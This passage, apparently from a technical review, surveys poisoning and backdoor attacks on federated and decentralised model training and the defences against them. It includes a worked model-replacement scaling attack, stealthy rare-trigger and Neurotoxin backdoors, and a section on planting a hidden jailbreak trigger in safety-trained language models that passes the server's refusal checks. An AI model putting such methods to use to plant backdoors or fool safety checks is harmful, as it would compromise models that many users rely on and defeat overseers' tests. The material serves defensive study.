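| Median | 82.4 | −18.8 | −34.6 | −20.5 | −26.1 |
| Trimmed mean | 80.4 | −38.6 | −52.4 | −16.0 | −51.2 |
| MultiKrum | 81.6 | −22.4 | −12.6 | −20.6 | −21.9 |
| FLTrust | 80.2 | −8.7 | no result | −7.7 | −8.8 |

The trimmed mean did no better than plain averaging against the A Little Is Enough attack. The XFED attackers had no contact with one another, yet they did about as much damage to the trimmed mean as Fang and colleagues' attack, in which the attackers had access to all the malicious contributors' updates and knew the operator's rule. The robust rules also lowered accuracy by 4 to 6 points on this task when nobody attacked, but by less than half a point on MNIST.

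Some newer defences did worse than older ones against the XFED attack. On MNIST, XFED cut accuracy by 12 to 15 percentage points when the defence was the median, the trimmed mean or MultiKrum. It cut accuracy by about 80 points with four more recent methods, leaving the models barely better than guessing. Mouri and colleagues designed the attack and chose the settings, so other researchers might find a smaller gap. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2022) examines whether anyone could control a fifth of the contributors in a working system.

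Attackers can also decide separately in each round whether to attack or to work honestly and build up trust, a case that Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider in *EnCAgg*. A rule that always discards a fixed number of updates throws away honest work when nobody attacks, and when all the attackers act together, there may be more of them than the rule allows for.

### Limits that apply to every rule

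If half of the contributors send 0 and the other half send 1, an operator who sees only the updates can't know which half is honest. If most contributors are dishonest, any rule that follows the larger group follows the attackers. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that a rule can guarantee that its error stays in proportion to the disagreement among honest contributors only if fewer than half of all contributors are dishonest (n > 2f).

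Even with an honest majority, a rule for combining updates can't always recover the exact average of the honest ones. Suppose up to two of ten contributors may be Byzantine, and eight send 0 while two send 1. If the two who sent 1 are lying, the honest updates are all 0, and so is their average. If the liars are instead two of those who sent 0, the honest updates are six 0s and two 1s, and their average is 0.25. The operator receives the same updates in both cases, so a rule that correctly outputs 0 in the first is wrong by 0.25 in the second.

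Bareilles and colleagues measure this with a robustness coefficient. It is the largest possible ratio of the squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average to the variance of the honest updates (their average squared distance from that average). In the example, the squared distance is 0.0625 and the variance is 0.1875, so the ratio is one third. The coefficient of any rule is at least f/(n − 2f), which is also one third here. With four possible liars among ten contributors, this lower bound rises to 2.

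Honest contributors disagree much more when their data differ. If eight hospitals treat adults and two treat children, the children's hospitals may send 1 for a weight while the others send 0. The median would then be 0 in every round, even if nobody was lying, and the model would learn nothing from the children's records on that weight. Plain averaging would give 0.2. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi showed that the problem applies to training as a whole, because no rule can remove all of the error when honest contributors' data differ.

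Contributors to an open language-model run have less of this problem, since they usually draw their text from one shared collection. Their updates still differ by chance, but larger batches reduce those differences.

### Using past rounds

The defences that Baruch and colleagues attacked all judge each round separately, which favours a patient attacker. Over 100 rounds, random errors in honest updates partly cancel out and add up to about 10 standard deviations. An attacker who pushes in the same direction by one standard deviation every round moves the model by 100 standard deviations. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi therefore argued in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2021) that operators should use information from past rounds.

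One way is to use momentum, where each contributor sends a running average of its gradients, made up, for example, of 90 percent of its previous average and 10 percent of its new gradient. If chance errors are independent from round to round, this cuts the standard deviation of honest updates to about 23 percent of its original value, which leaves attackers less room to hide among them. In the earlier example, the honest average for a weight was 0.05 and the standard deviation 0.1, and attackers could push the median to −0.125. With momentum, the standard deviation is 0.023, and the same attack pushes the median only to 0.01. The weight still moves in the right direction, but at a fifth of the speed it would without the attack.

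The operator then applies a robust rule to the running averages. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) analyses this combination. The averages include old gradients, which become out of date as the model changes. Averaging also doesn't remove differences caused by the hospitals' data, since a children's hospital differs from the others in much the same way every round.

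### What the 2026 analysis adds to MultiKrum

MultiKrum scores the updates as Krum does, then averages the m updates with the lowest scores instead of adopting one. In the example with 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1 and 100, setting m to 4 gives an average of 1.0. Averaging 90 honest updates that differ only by chance cuts the error to about a ninth of a single update's. Bareilles and colleagues list several experiments in which MultiKrum beat Krum on speed and robustness, and say that practitioners prefer it.

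The 2017 paper proposed MultiKrum without proving that it was robust. Bareilles and colleagues describe their proof as the first, but the 2022 paper on momentums had already proved a guarantee for a slightly adapted version. The 2026 paper adds a precise definition of the worst case and upper and lower limits on it, so an operator can see how loose a guarantee is. The next table gives these limits for 100 contributors, 10 of them Byzantine, with MultiKrum averaging 90 updates. Lower coefficients are better.

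| Rule | Worst-case coefficient is at least | and at most |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.20 | 6.56 |
| MultiKrum | 0.50 | 2.62 |
| Any rule | 0.125 | no general limit |

*Fixing by Mixing* (2023) had already given an upper limit of 6.75 for Krum, so the improvement on that limit is small. MultiKrum's guarantee is much better than Krum's, but the two ranges overlap between 1.20 and 2.62, so the limits do not prove that MultiKrum's worst case is better at these numbers. They also do not show how much better than both some other rule might be.

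*Fixing by Mixing* also proposes improving existing rules by mixing each update with its nearest neighbours before applying the rule. Like MultiKrum, this lets more contributors' updates influence the result.

### Scoring updates on trusted data

The limits on dishonest majorities apply when the operator can only compare contributors' updates with each other. An operator with some trustworthy data can judge each update separately, so it doesn't need most contributors to be honest.

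Zeno, one of the earlier methods of this kind, tests updates by comparing the loss on data that the server holds. FLTrust instead compares the direction of each update with that of an update the server computes itself on a small, checked set of examples, called the root dataset. It gives each contributor a trust score based on the cosine similarity between the two updates, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose a model has two weights and the server's update is (1, 1). An honest update of (1.2, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.98. An attacker's update of (1, −0.5), which has the same sign as the server's update for only one weight, has a similarity of 0.32, so it gets much less weight in the combined update. An update of (−1, −1) has a similarity of −1 and gets no weight.

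In Mouri and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, FLTrust lost 8.8 points under the XFED attack, while the best of the other three robust rules lost 21.9. But trusted data is not always enough. Fang and colleagues discarded the updates that caused the largest loss on a validation set before applying a robust rule. This worked against the attacks they had designed for the trimmed mean but not against those for Krum.

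Xiao and colleagues use a root dataset to correct updates instead of discarding them. The server turns each update towards its own reference direction, with a larger turn when the two disagree more. They prove that training still converges with larger shares of attackers than usual defences allow. But an honest contributor with unusual data gets the same correction as an attacker, so the model may lose some of the useful information in that contributor's update.

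The root dataset also has to resemble the contributors' data. If the server in the hospital example had only adult records, its reference update would point away from the children's hospitals' honest updates, which would then receive low scores. Mouri and colleagues object that the server in federated learning should not hold any of the contributors' data. A hospital network might avoid this problem by using records that patients have agreed to share, but these may not be typical of the rest. Because the root dataset is small, the server's own update also contains considerable random error.

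Zhang and colleagues rely on trusted contributors instead of trusted data. Their method needs at least two contributors who are certainly honest, and the server uses those contributors' updates to decide which cluster of updates is genuine. They say that Zeno and FLTrust perform much worse against attackers who change their behaviour from round to round. The method is better suited to institutions that know each other than to a network of anonymous phones. It fails if a trusted contributor later turns dishonest, as a BOINC host with a good record could.

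In an open language-model run, trusted data is much easier to obtain because the operator can use the training text without breaking a promise of privacy. Gauntlet, the system that scores updates in Covenant-72B, relies on this and mainly requires computing time.

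## The model-replacement attack on federated learning

An attacker who plants a backdoor wants the training to succeed, because nobody will use a model that performs badly. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) showed that a single contributor could plant a backdoor in one round by replacing the shared model with its own version.

The model-replacement attack was designed for federated learning on phones. The attacker has taken over one or a few phones, perhaps through malware, and controls their data, their training program and the updates they send to the server. The attacker has no influence over the other phones or the server's rule for combining updates.

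Some earlier backdoors in image models used a pattern of pixels as the trigger, so the attacker had to alter each picture before showing it to the model. Bagdasaryan and colleagues mainly used triggers that occur in ordinary inputs. One of their backdoors made an image classifier label cars with racing stripes as birds, and another made a word predictor complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". A user who types that phrase unknowingly triggers the backdoor and sees a suggestion that advertises a restaurant.

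### Ten contributors, one of them an attacker

In federated learning, contributors send weight changes instead of gradients, so the server adds their average to the shared weights instead of subtracting it.

Suppose the server picks ten contributors, including the attacker, and one weight in the shared model is 0.50. The attacker has trained a copy of the model on a mix of ordinary and doctored examples, and in that copy the weight is 0.80. Training has nearly converged, so the nine honest contributors send only small changes to the weight, some up and some down, which add up to 0.01.

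If the attacker sends the difference of 0.30, the sum is 0.31 and the average is 0.031. The weight moves to 0.531, about a tenth of the way to the attacker's value, and later rounds tend to pull it back. If the attacker multiplies the difference by ten and sends 3.0, the sum is 3.01, the average is 0.301 and the weight moves to 0.801. This happens to every weight in the same round, so the shared model becomes almost a copy of the attacker's.

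In general, let G be the shared model, X the attacker's backdoored copy, m the number of contributors in the round and H the sum of the honest changes. The attacker sends m(X − G), and the new shared model is

G + (m(X − G) + H)/m = X + H/m.

The attacker misses the target by H/m, which was 0.001 in the example. Unlike Chloe, who needed an estimate of the other gradients to set the weight to exactly the value she wanted, this attacker can ignore the other contributors as long as their changes nearly cancel.

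Whether the honest changes cancel depends on the stage of training. Early on, everyone's data pushes the model in much the same direction. If each of the nine honest contributors sent +0.20, H/m would be 0.18 and the weight would end up at 0.98 instead of 0.80. Near convergence, the remaining changes mostly reflect the quirks of each person's data, so they tend to cancel more, but the cancellation can still be poor. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2020) reports experiments in which the honest changes did not cancel, and it uses a multiplier between 1 and the number of contributors instead of the full number.

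The attacker also needs some idea of how many updates the server averages and how far it moves the shared model each round. *Attack of the Tails* (Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2020) lists near-perfect knowledge of such details as a requirement for the attack. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that a rough estimate can be enough. In their word-prediction test, a smaller multiplier still gave a high attack success rate, and a larger one did not ruin the model's accuracy.

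### How well the attack worked

In one test, Bagdasaryan and colleagues divided CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, among 100 simulated contributors, and the server picked 10 per round. They tried backdoors triggered by cars with racing stripes, green cars, and cars in front of a vertically striped wall. CIFAR-10 contains between 12 and 30 pictures of each kind, and only the attacker had them. For each backdoor, the researchers held back three pictures and measured the attack success rate on 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of them. This is a fairly easy test, because it shows only that the trigger works on variations of a few photographs.

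The second test was next-word prediction on Reddit posts. Each of about 83,000 users counted as a contributor, and the server picked 100 per round. The model predicted the next word correctly about 19 percent of the time, which is close to the best for models of this kind.

In both tests, a single attacker took part in a single round. The attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100 percent, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not drop. When the attacker trained on doctored data but did not multiply the result, the backdoor failed.

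The researchers then continued training for 95 rounds without the attacker. In the image model, the attack success rate dropped and later rose again. They explain that the attacker had trained in small steps to stay close to the shared model. Most models that close to it lack the backdoor, so the first honest updates removed it. But the attack had also moved the shared model towards the backdoor, and further training often led back to it. The attack success rate did not dip in the word predictor, because most of its weights represent individual words and a contributor changes only the weights for words in their own posts.

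Backdoors on common phrases faded faster than those on rarer ones. One of the weaker backdoors, which completed "like driving" with "Jeep", still worked for more than 20 rounds. Backdoors planted late in training tended to last much longer than those from the first rounds, which disappeared quickly. The attacker could also plant ten backdoors at once. Each worked at least 90 percent of the time, and accuracy on ordinary text fell by less than 1 percent.

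An attacker with several phones gets more chances to take part in training. In the image test, an attacker using model replacement with 1 percent of the contributors did as well as one who controlled 20 percent but only poisoned their data. In the word test, 8 contributors out of 80,000 were enough for an average attack success rate of 50 percent, even though a server choosing 100 contributors at random per round would pick one of those eight only about once in 100 rounds. To have the same effect, data poisoning needed 400 contributors according to the paper's introduction, or 2.5 percent (about 2,000) according to its results.

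The rules from the previous section gave mixed protection. Krum made the attack easier because it tends to pick an update close to the shared model and adopts it whole, so the attacker does not need to scale up its update. In a test with 1,000 contributors in one round, a tiny fraction of attackers made Krum very likely to pick a malicious update. The coordinate-wise median blocks a single oversized update, but it lowered the word predictor's accuracy from 19.3 to 16.2 percent even with no attacker present. Both rules also require the server to see each update, but secure aggregation reveals only the sum of the updates.

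### Limiting the length of each update

*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) tested a simpler defence called norm clipping. The norm, or length, of an update is the square root of the sum of its squared parameter changes. The operator sets a limit C, and the server shrinks any longer update to length C without changing its direction. When the server averages m updates, one attacker can move the model by at most C/m per round.

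Suppose the backdoored copy is at a distance of 3 from the shared model, and the server averages ten updates. If the server doesn't limit the length of updates, the attacker can send one of length 30 and replace the model in one round. A limit of 2 reduces the attacker's effect on the model to 0.2, a fifteenth of the distance. Honest updates shorter than 2 are unchanged, and the operator doesn't need to identify the attacker.

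The second part of the defence adds a small random number to every weight after averaging. Clipping and adding noise is also the usual way to provide differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the trained model can reveal about any one person's data. A useful privacy guarantee requires much more noise than Sun and colleagues added, so they call their version weak differential privacy.

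Sun and colleagues tested it on handwritten digits from 3,383 people, with 30 contributors per round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. They assumed the attacker knew the limit and kept every update just within it. They also let honest contributors hold correctly labelled examples of the same 7s, which Bagdasaryan and colleagues had not done in their main image test.

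With one attacker in every round, a limit of 3 on update length stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy on other digits. In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates were shorter than 2, so the limit rarely affected them. A limit of 5 alone did not stop the backdoor, but adding noise weakened it. Even without a defence, the attack worked less well once the attackers' share fell below 1 percent. This looks at odds with the 8 contributors in 80,000. The honest contributors' correct examples probably explain part of the difference, because they train the model to undo the backdoor.

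In other experiments, clipping helped less with text. *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports that on CIFAR-10, clipping cut the attack success rate from 90 to 26 percent without hurting ordinary accuracy, and a tighter clipping limit with added noise cut it to 16 percent. On Reddit comments, three backdoors still worked 60 to 70 percent of the time with clipping, and adding noise lowered the success rates of two of them by only about five points.

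Bagdasaryan and colleagues also tried clipping and noise, with 1,000 contributors per round. The attack still worked for some sentences when the attacker controlled at least 5 percent of the contributors. With a clipping limit of C, fifty attackers who send the same update can move the average by 50 × C/1,000, or C/20, as much as one attacker could among 20 contributors. Five of the ten backdoors needed updates longer than a clipping limit of 15 and so dropped out of one test. The settings that stopped the rest also greatly reduced the model's ordinary accuracy.

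Much therefore depends on choosing C well, and Sun and colleagues offer no rule for that. They also warn that an attacker who can take part in many rounds may have better strategies than the ones they tried.

### Rare inputs and slow attacks

In the example with a limit of 2, the attacker could still cover the distance of 3 in fifteen rounds of 0.2 each. How close an attacker gets in practice depends on how much of this progress honest updates undo between attacks. Suppose the server picks the attacker once every ten rounds. If honest updates undo nothing, the attacker reaches 3 after fifteen attacks, or about 150 rounds. If they undo 2 percent of the attacker's progress in every round, about 18 percent is lost between one attack and the next, and the progress levels off at about 1.1.

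Wang and colleagues looked for backdoors that honest updates would not undo. They used inputs that are easy to recognise but that hardly any contributor has. For the CIFAR-10 model, they labelled pictures of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks, because the dataset contains none of that airline's planes. For a digit-recognition model, they used 7s from old Swedish church records. For a model that classifies the sentiment of tweets, they labelled praise of the Greek film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative. Honest contributors lack such examples, so their training does not correct the model, and an ordinary accuracy test would not include them either.

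They ran five tasks with between 200 and 80,000 contributors and found that the backdoors took hold when the attacker controlled 0.5 to 1 percent of them. In the tests against defences, the attacker took part once every ten rounds. An attacker who kept the copy close to the shared model during training got past clipping, Krum, MultiKrum, weak noise and a rule based on the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates). An attacker who only poisoned data usually failed against Krum and MultiKrum, because training on the poisoned examples made the updates unusually large, but succeeded against clipping and the geometric median, probably by adding a little of the backdoor each time. Less frequent attacks took longer but still planted the backdoor if training went on long enough.

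The attack's success depends on how rare the trigger inputs are. When honest contributors held half of these inputs with correct labels, the attack was weaker but still fairly strong, and it weakened further as the honest share rose. An operator who knew the trigger could add correctly labeled examples of it to the training data, but the attacker chooses the trigger in secret.

Defences that stopped these backdoors also hurt honest contributors with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest contributors correctly labelled pictures of Southwest planes. Krum never selected their updates, and MultiKrum selected them only when several of the ten happened to take part in the same round. Adding enough noise suppressed the backdoor but lowered the model's accuracy, especially on Southwest planes. The children's hospitals face the same problem, because their honest updates also look like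 an attack.

Finding a backdoor in the finished model isn't easy either. Wang and colleagues proved that deciding whether a network differs anywhere from the correct function is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't rule out methods that find many typical backdoors.

How long a backdoor lasts matters most when the attacker leaves before training ends. In *Neurotoxin*, Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022) studied why backdoors fade. Honest updates concentrate their changes in a small share of the weights and overwrite a backdoor that relies on those weights. In their experiments, the attacker instead placed the backdoor in weights that honest contributors rarely change much. The table shows how many rounds the attack success rate stayed above 50 percent after the attacker left, for word prediction on Reddit posts. All results are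 with clipping.

| Test | Rounds with an attacker | Ordinary backdoor lasted | Neurotoxin backdoor lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-word trigger | 80 | 78 | 123 |
| One-word trigger | 80 | 32 | 122 |
| 100 contributors per round | 150 | 56 | 154 |
| Same three-word trigger, fewer attack rounds | 40 | 17 | 70 |
| The same, with added noise | 40 | 13 | 41 |

In the third test, only 150 of the 300,000 updates came from the attacker. Clipping did slow the attack, since even an ordinary backdoor needed at least 40 rounds to reach full strength, compared with one round for model replacement. Noise shortened the life of both kinds of backdoor but hurt the Neurotoxin backdoor more, because honest training had barely disturbed the weights it uses. *Chameleon* (2023) reports another method for image models, whose backdoors last 1.2 to 4 times as long as earlier ones under clipping.

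A 2026 paper, *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory*, still calls model replacement highly effective but considers it less realistic than attacks over many rounds, and adds that a lone attacker's backdoor may fade. Fading would help protect a service that keeps training on its users' phones more than an open language-model run, which eventually ends. An attacker who contributes until the last round doesn't need a backdoor that survives hundreds of honest rounds.

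### A hidden jailbreak in a language model

Most of these experiments used small models, and the largest that Zhang, Panda and colleagues tested had 120 million parameters. *Ghost in the Cloud* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies modern language models that already have safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. The attacker wants a secret trigger that works as a jailbreak, an input that gets past those refusals, in everyone's copy of the final model.

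The contributors train as in federated learning, and one of them is malicious. A blog summary of work by Tang and colleagues describes two settings, one where contributors take many local steps between exchanges and one in the style of INTELLECT-1. The attack uses LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

The server runs two checks on each model that a contributor uploads before combining it with the rest. One rejects the model if it performs poorly on useful tasks, and the other tests whether it complies with harmful requests. Together they catch an attacker who simply trains a copy to answer everything, because that copy gives harmful answers during the test and may also have become worse at ordinary tasks.

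Tang and colleagues' attacker evades both checks. The attacker trains the model to refuse harmful requests that lack the trigger, so the model behaves safely when the server tests it. The attacker also limits changes that would reduce performance on useful tasks. On three widely used models, a single attacker reached an attack success rate of 80 percent, while the checks detected only 7 percent of the malicious updates.

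The low detection rate is less surprising than it looks, because the server doesn't know the trigger and so never tests for it. The experiment adds evidence that the backdoor survives averaging with honest updates in models of this kind, and that the attacker gives up little by hiding it.

The exact figures are less certain. In a July 2025 workshop version, Tang and colleagues reported more than 70 percent success and less than 5 percent detection on two models, and mentioned "a few attackers" in the experiments. The blog summary gives 74 to 93 percent success and under 5 percent detection. In all three accounts, the attack usually works and the checks rarely detect it.

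The result applies to fine-tuning a model that already refuses harmful requests. It doesn't necessarily hold for pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text, because the model has no refusals to get around at that stage. Later safety training might weaken a backdoor inserted during pretraining or leave it intact. The 7 percent figure also covers only two particular checks, so it doesn't show how well the attack would work against norm clipping, a robust aggregation rule, or a validator that scores every update against the others.

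Outsiders have other ways to plant a backdoor. *The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026) considers model owners who hand training to outside computer providers, any of whom could insert rare triggers. *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training* (Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who controls one pipeline stage. In reinforcement learning, a contributor can poison the text that others train on.

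An attacker gains little from a hidden jailbreak if the operator publishes the weights, because anyone can then remove the refusals with some fine-tuning. The attacker gains much more if the model runs behind a company's website and the company relies on those refusals. A backdoor aimed at other users, like the one that recommends pasta in Astoria, works in both cases.

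## Federated learning on phones: how much poisoning is realistic

In most experiments so far, the attacker controlled between 0.5 and 20 percent of the contributors. Whether an attacker could control that share of the phones in a working system depends on how the system admits phones and what information its server receives. Google has described both in unusual detail for Gboard, its Android keyboard. Gboard uses small language models, with a few million weights each, to suggest words and correct typing.

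### How a phone joined a round

For years, phones did the training themselves, in a system that *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (Bonawitz, Eichner and colleagues, 2019) describes. A phone was available for training only when it was idle, charging and on an unmetered connection such as home Wi-Fi. The server picked some of these phones, which trained on what their owners had typed. Between 6 and 10 percent of phones dropped out of a typical round, so the server selected 30 percent more than it needed.

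Google wanted phones to take part anonymously, so it could not ask owners to identify themselves. Instead, it used remote attestation, an Android service that checks that a phone is genuine and running the real app. Bonawitz and colleagues say this gives "some protection" against poisoning through compromised devices.

A round in 2019 typically had a few hundred phones. *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports rounds of 6,500, which made differential privacy practical. Each phone capped the length of its update, at 5 in one model, and the server added random noise scaled to seven times that cap to hide any one person's influence. The server then divided the total by the number of phones, which reduces noise of 35 per weight to 0.07 in a round of 500 phones and 0.005 in a round of 6,500.

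With this limit, one phone can move the average by at most 5/6,500, or about 0.0008. But the phone did the shortening itself, and a timer on the phone enforced the wait of two to six days between turns. An attacker who altered the software could try to skip both, and Xu and colleagues' privacy guarantee covers only "well-behaved clients". In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, Wang, Tong and colleagues (2025) build attacks on this weakness in related systems, where each phone also adds its own noise. They say that skipping both steps makes an attack much stronger.

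### Adding up numbers nobody can read

The server could clip the updates again on arrival, but only if it can read them, and that exposes private text. *Two Models are Better than One* (Suliman and Leith, 2022) recovered the words a user had typed, and much of their order, from the training of Gboard's next-word model. Adding noise on the phone did not prevent this.

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates without learning any single one. Suppose Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's phones have updates of 4, 2 and 3 for one weight. Each pair of phones first agrees on a secret random number, called a mask, which one phone adds to its update and the other subtracts. Ana and Ben share 57, Ana and Chloe share 21, and Ben and Chloe share 88. Arithmetic wraps around at 100, so 109 becomes 9 and −6 becomes 94.

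| Phone | Update | Masks | Upload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4 | +57, +21 | 82 |
| Ben | 2 | −57, +88 | 33 |
| Chloe | 3 | −21, −88 | 94 |

The three uploads add up to 209, which wraps around to 9, the sum of the real updates. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. The server learns nothing about an update from a single upload, because with random masks Ana's upload could have been any number from 0 to 99 whatever her update was. The real system rounds updates to whole numbers and uses a range so large that an honest total never wraps.

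If Chloe's phone loses its connection before uploading, her masks no longer cancel, and Ana's and Ben's uploads add up to 15 instead of 6. The remaining phones then reveal enough secret information for the server to remove the two leftover masks, which add up to 109, or 9 after wrapping.

The server's work grows with the square of the number of phones, so Google ran the protocol in groups of at most a few hundred and then combined the groups' totals without masks. It was still slow, and in 2023 Google used it for only two of more than twenty Gboard language models.

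Hiding individual updates also hides attacks. If Chloe sends 90 instead of 3, her upload is 81 instead of 94, which looks no more suspicious. The server may notice that the total, 96, is unusually high, but it can't tell which phone is responsible. Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and scoring on trusted data all need individual updates, so they don't work on a total. The server could throw away the whole round, but then one attacker could stop the training by spoiling every round.

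### Proving that a hidden update is small

Some researchers have tried to let the server check an update it can't read. In *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021), each phone sends a commitment for every weight along with its masked update. A commitment fixes a value without revealing it. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) gives the basic formula as g^x · h^r, where x is the hidden value, r is a random secret, and g and h are public. Multiplying two commitments adds their exponents, which gives a commitment to the sum of the two values. The server can therefore check that the commitments match the total it recovered.

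The phone also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the server verify that the hidden values stay within a limit without revealing anything else about them. If the limit in the example were 10, Chloe could no longer send 90. The proof stays short even for large models, but the time to produce and check it grows in proportion to the number of weights.

In *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), the phones check each other's updates. Each phone splits its update and its proof into pieces and gives one to every other phone. With 100 phones, ten of them malicious, any eleven pieces are enough to rebuild the update and proof, but the attackers' ten pieces reveal nothing. The server can correct for false reports from the malicious checkers, drop the invalid updates and add up the rest, so the attackers can't block the round. In a test of that size on handwritten digits, a round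 took 2.4 seconds, and the model was as accurate as one trained without attackers.

EIFFeL can enforce many checks besides a length limit, including comparisons with a reference update. Neither system can prove that an update is honest, though, so if the length limit is 10, Chloe can send a malicious update of length 10 in every round.

Combining privacy with filtering is also easy to get wrong. Instead of proofs, ShieldFL uses two servers that compare encrypted updates by direction, as FLTrust does, and filter out those that look poisoned. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning Scheme with Mitigating Model Poisoning Attacks* that ShieldFL hides every update in a round with the same random noise. In the one-weight example, noise of 50 would turn the updates into 54, 52 and 53. Anyone who sees these numbers and knows that Chloe sent 3 can work out the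 noise, and then Ana's 4 and Ben's 2. An attacker who sees the masked updates therefore needs only one compromised phone to expose everyone else's. Wu and colleagues' repaired version protects privacy as long as the two servers don't collude, but it can't guarantee a correct result if one server is malicious.

### Moving the training off the phone

Google has since changed the system in a way that avoids much of this conflict. According to *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), at the end of 2025 Gboard was already using trusted execution environments to discover new words, but not yet to train models. A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps its memory secret even from the machine's owner and can prove which program it is running. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by September 2026 Google was training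 Gboard models in these environments.

A phone now uploads its encrypted training data once, instead of sending model updates. It first checks that the program that will process the data appears in a public log. Only that program receives the decryption key. It does all the training on Google's servers and releases only results with noise added. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, an English model trained this way matched the existing one on typing speed and corrections. It took three weeks to train instead of two months, with a privacy budget one third the size (a smaller budget means a stronger guarantee).

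Daly and colleagues present this as a gain in privacy and speed, but it should also make poisoning harder. A compromised phone can still upload false text, but it no longer computes the update, so it can't send an arbitrary one or skip the shortening. That rules out model replacement as long as the hardware is secure, though they acknowledge that current hardware of this kind has known weaknesses.

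The change also removes an advantage for an attacker who runs many phones. The old server was more likely to pick phones that were available often or at unpopular hours, and an attacker can keep phones plugged in all night. In one 38-day run for a Japanese model, only 8.5 million of the 35.5 million available phones contributed. The new system collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used them all equally. With 3,000 rounds of 6,500 phones, each upload is used only once or twice.

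### How many phones could an attacker control?

In *Back to the Drawing Board*, Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that research on poisoning assumed far too many malicious participants. Gboard has about a billion installations, so the common assumption that an attacker controls 25 percent of participants would mean 250 million phones. Phones to modify cost about $25 each, and the attacker would also have to avoid Android's security checks and keep up with changes to Google's software. Somebody with that many hacked phones could make money more directly, for example through bank fraud.

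"Back to the Drawing Board: A Critical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Production Federated ..." considers it realistic for an attacker to control up to 0.01 percent of phones for model poisoning, which requires control of the phone's software, and up to 0.1 percent for data poisoning, which requires only false data. These limits come from surveys and discussions among experts, not from counts of hacked phones, and two of the paper's four researchers worked at Google. Even 0.01 percent of a billion phones is 100,000, which would cost $2.5 million at $25 each.

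The paper then tests attacks meant to reduce overall accuracy against plain averaging with no defence. The table gives the accuracy in percent, taken from the paper's introduction. FEMNIST is a set of handwritten letters and digits, and Purchase is a set of shopping records.

| Dataset | Contributors | Picked per round | No attack | 0.1% poison their data | 0.01% poison their updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
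| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 25 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

The FEMNIST figures are uncertain because the results section of the same paper gives different losses, about 5 points for data poisoning and 2 points for model poisoning. The percentage can't be a head count for CIFAR-10, since 0.01 percent of 1,000 contributors is a tenth of a contributor.

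A loss of 9 or 10 points from so few attackers is considerable. Shejwalkar and colleagues acknowledge that larger rounds strengthen model poisoning under plain averaging, and Gboard's rounds are larger. When the server picks 50 phones per round and 0.01 percent of phones are malicious, about one round in 200 includes an attacker, so a run of 500 rounds has two or three such rounds. With 6,500 phones per round, nearly half of all rounds include one. The reported accuracy is also the best the model reached in any round, so it doesn't reflect later damage.

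The results with defences are much more convincing. With norm clipping, MultiKrum or the trimmed mean, the same shares of attackers lowered accuracy by at most 1 point on all three datasets. Even with 1 percent of contributors malicious, most losses stayed below 1 point. In a longer test of 5,000 rounds, with 0.1 percent of contributors poisoning their updates, accuracy fell by less than 5 points with clipping and did not fall with the other two rules. Clipping takes far less computation than MultiKrum. Against data poisoning, capping how much data each phone may use was highly effective.

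Shejwalkar and colleagues found that data poisoning had no effect on federated learning among hospitals or banks, even under plain averaging. They did not test model poisoning in that setting because they think an attacker is unlikely to break into a professionally run system and stay inside it throughout training.

### Backdoors and smaller targets

These experiments cover only general sabotage. Shejwalkar and colleagues chose it because it affects every user and an operator may never notice a drop of a few points in accuracy. They concede in an appendix that simply mislabelling data can plant a backdoor despite the best defences. In the model-replacement experiments, 8 attackers among 80,000 Reddit users, exactly 0.01 percent, planted backdoors that worked half the time on average.

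That result relied on oversized updates. Lycklama and colleagues confirmed that limiting the length of updates stops such attacks. They found that the limit also stopped an attacker who took part in every round if the backdoor concerned common inputs, such as green cars, but was of limited use for rare inputs, such as Southwest Airlines planes.

However, their attacker supplied one in 30 or 40 updates in every round, far more than 0.01 percent. In earlier tests, rare-input backdoors needed 0.5 to 1 percent of contributors. The Neurotoxin attacker came closest to the realistic range, supplying 150 of 300,000 updates, or 0.05 percent. But those made up 1 percent of the updates in the 150 rounds it joined. None of these experiments planted a backdoor with 0.01 percent of contributors against an enforced limit.

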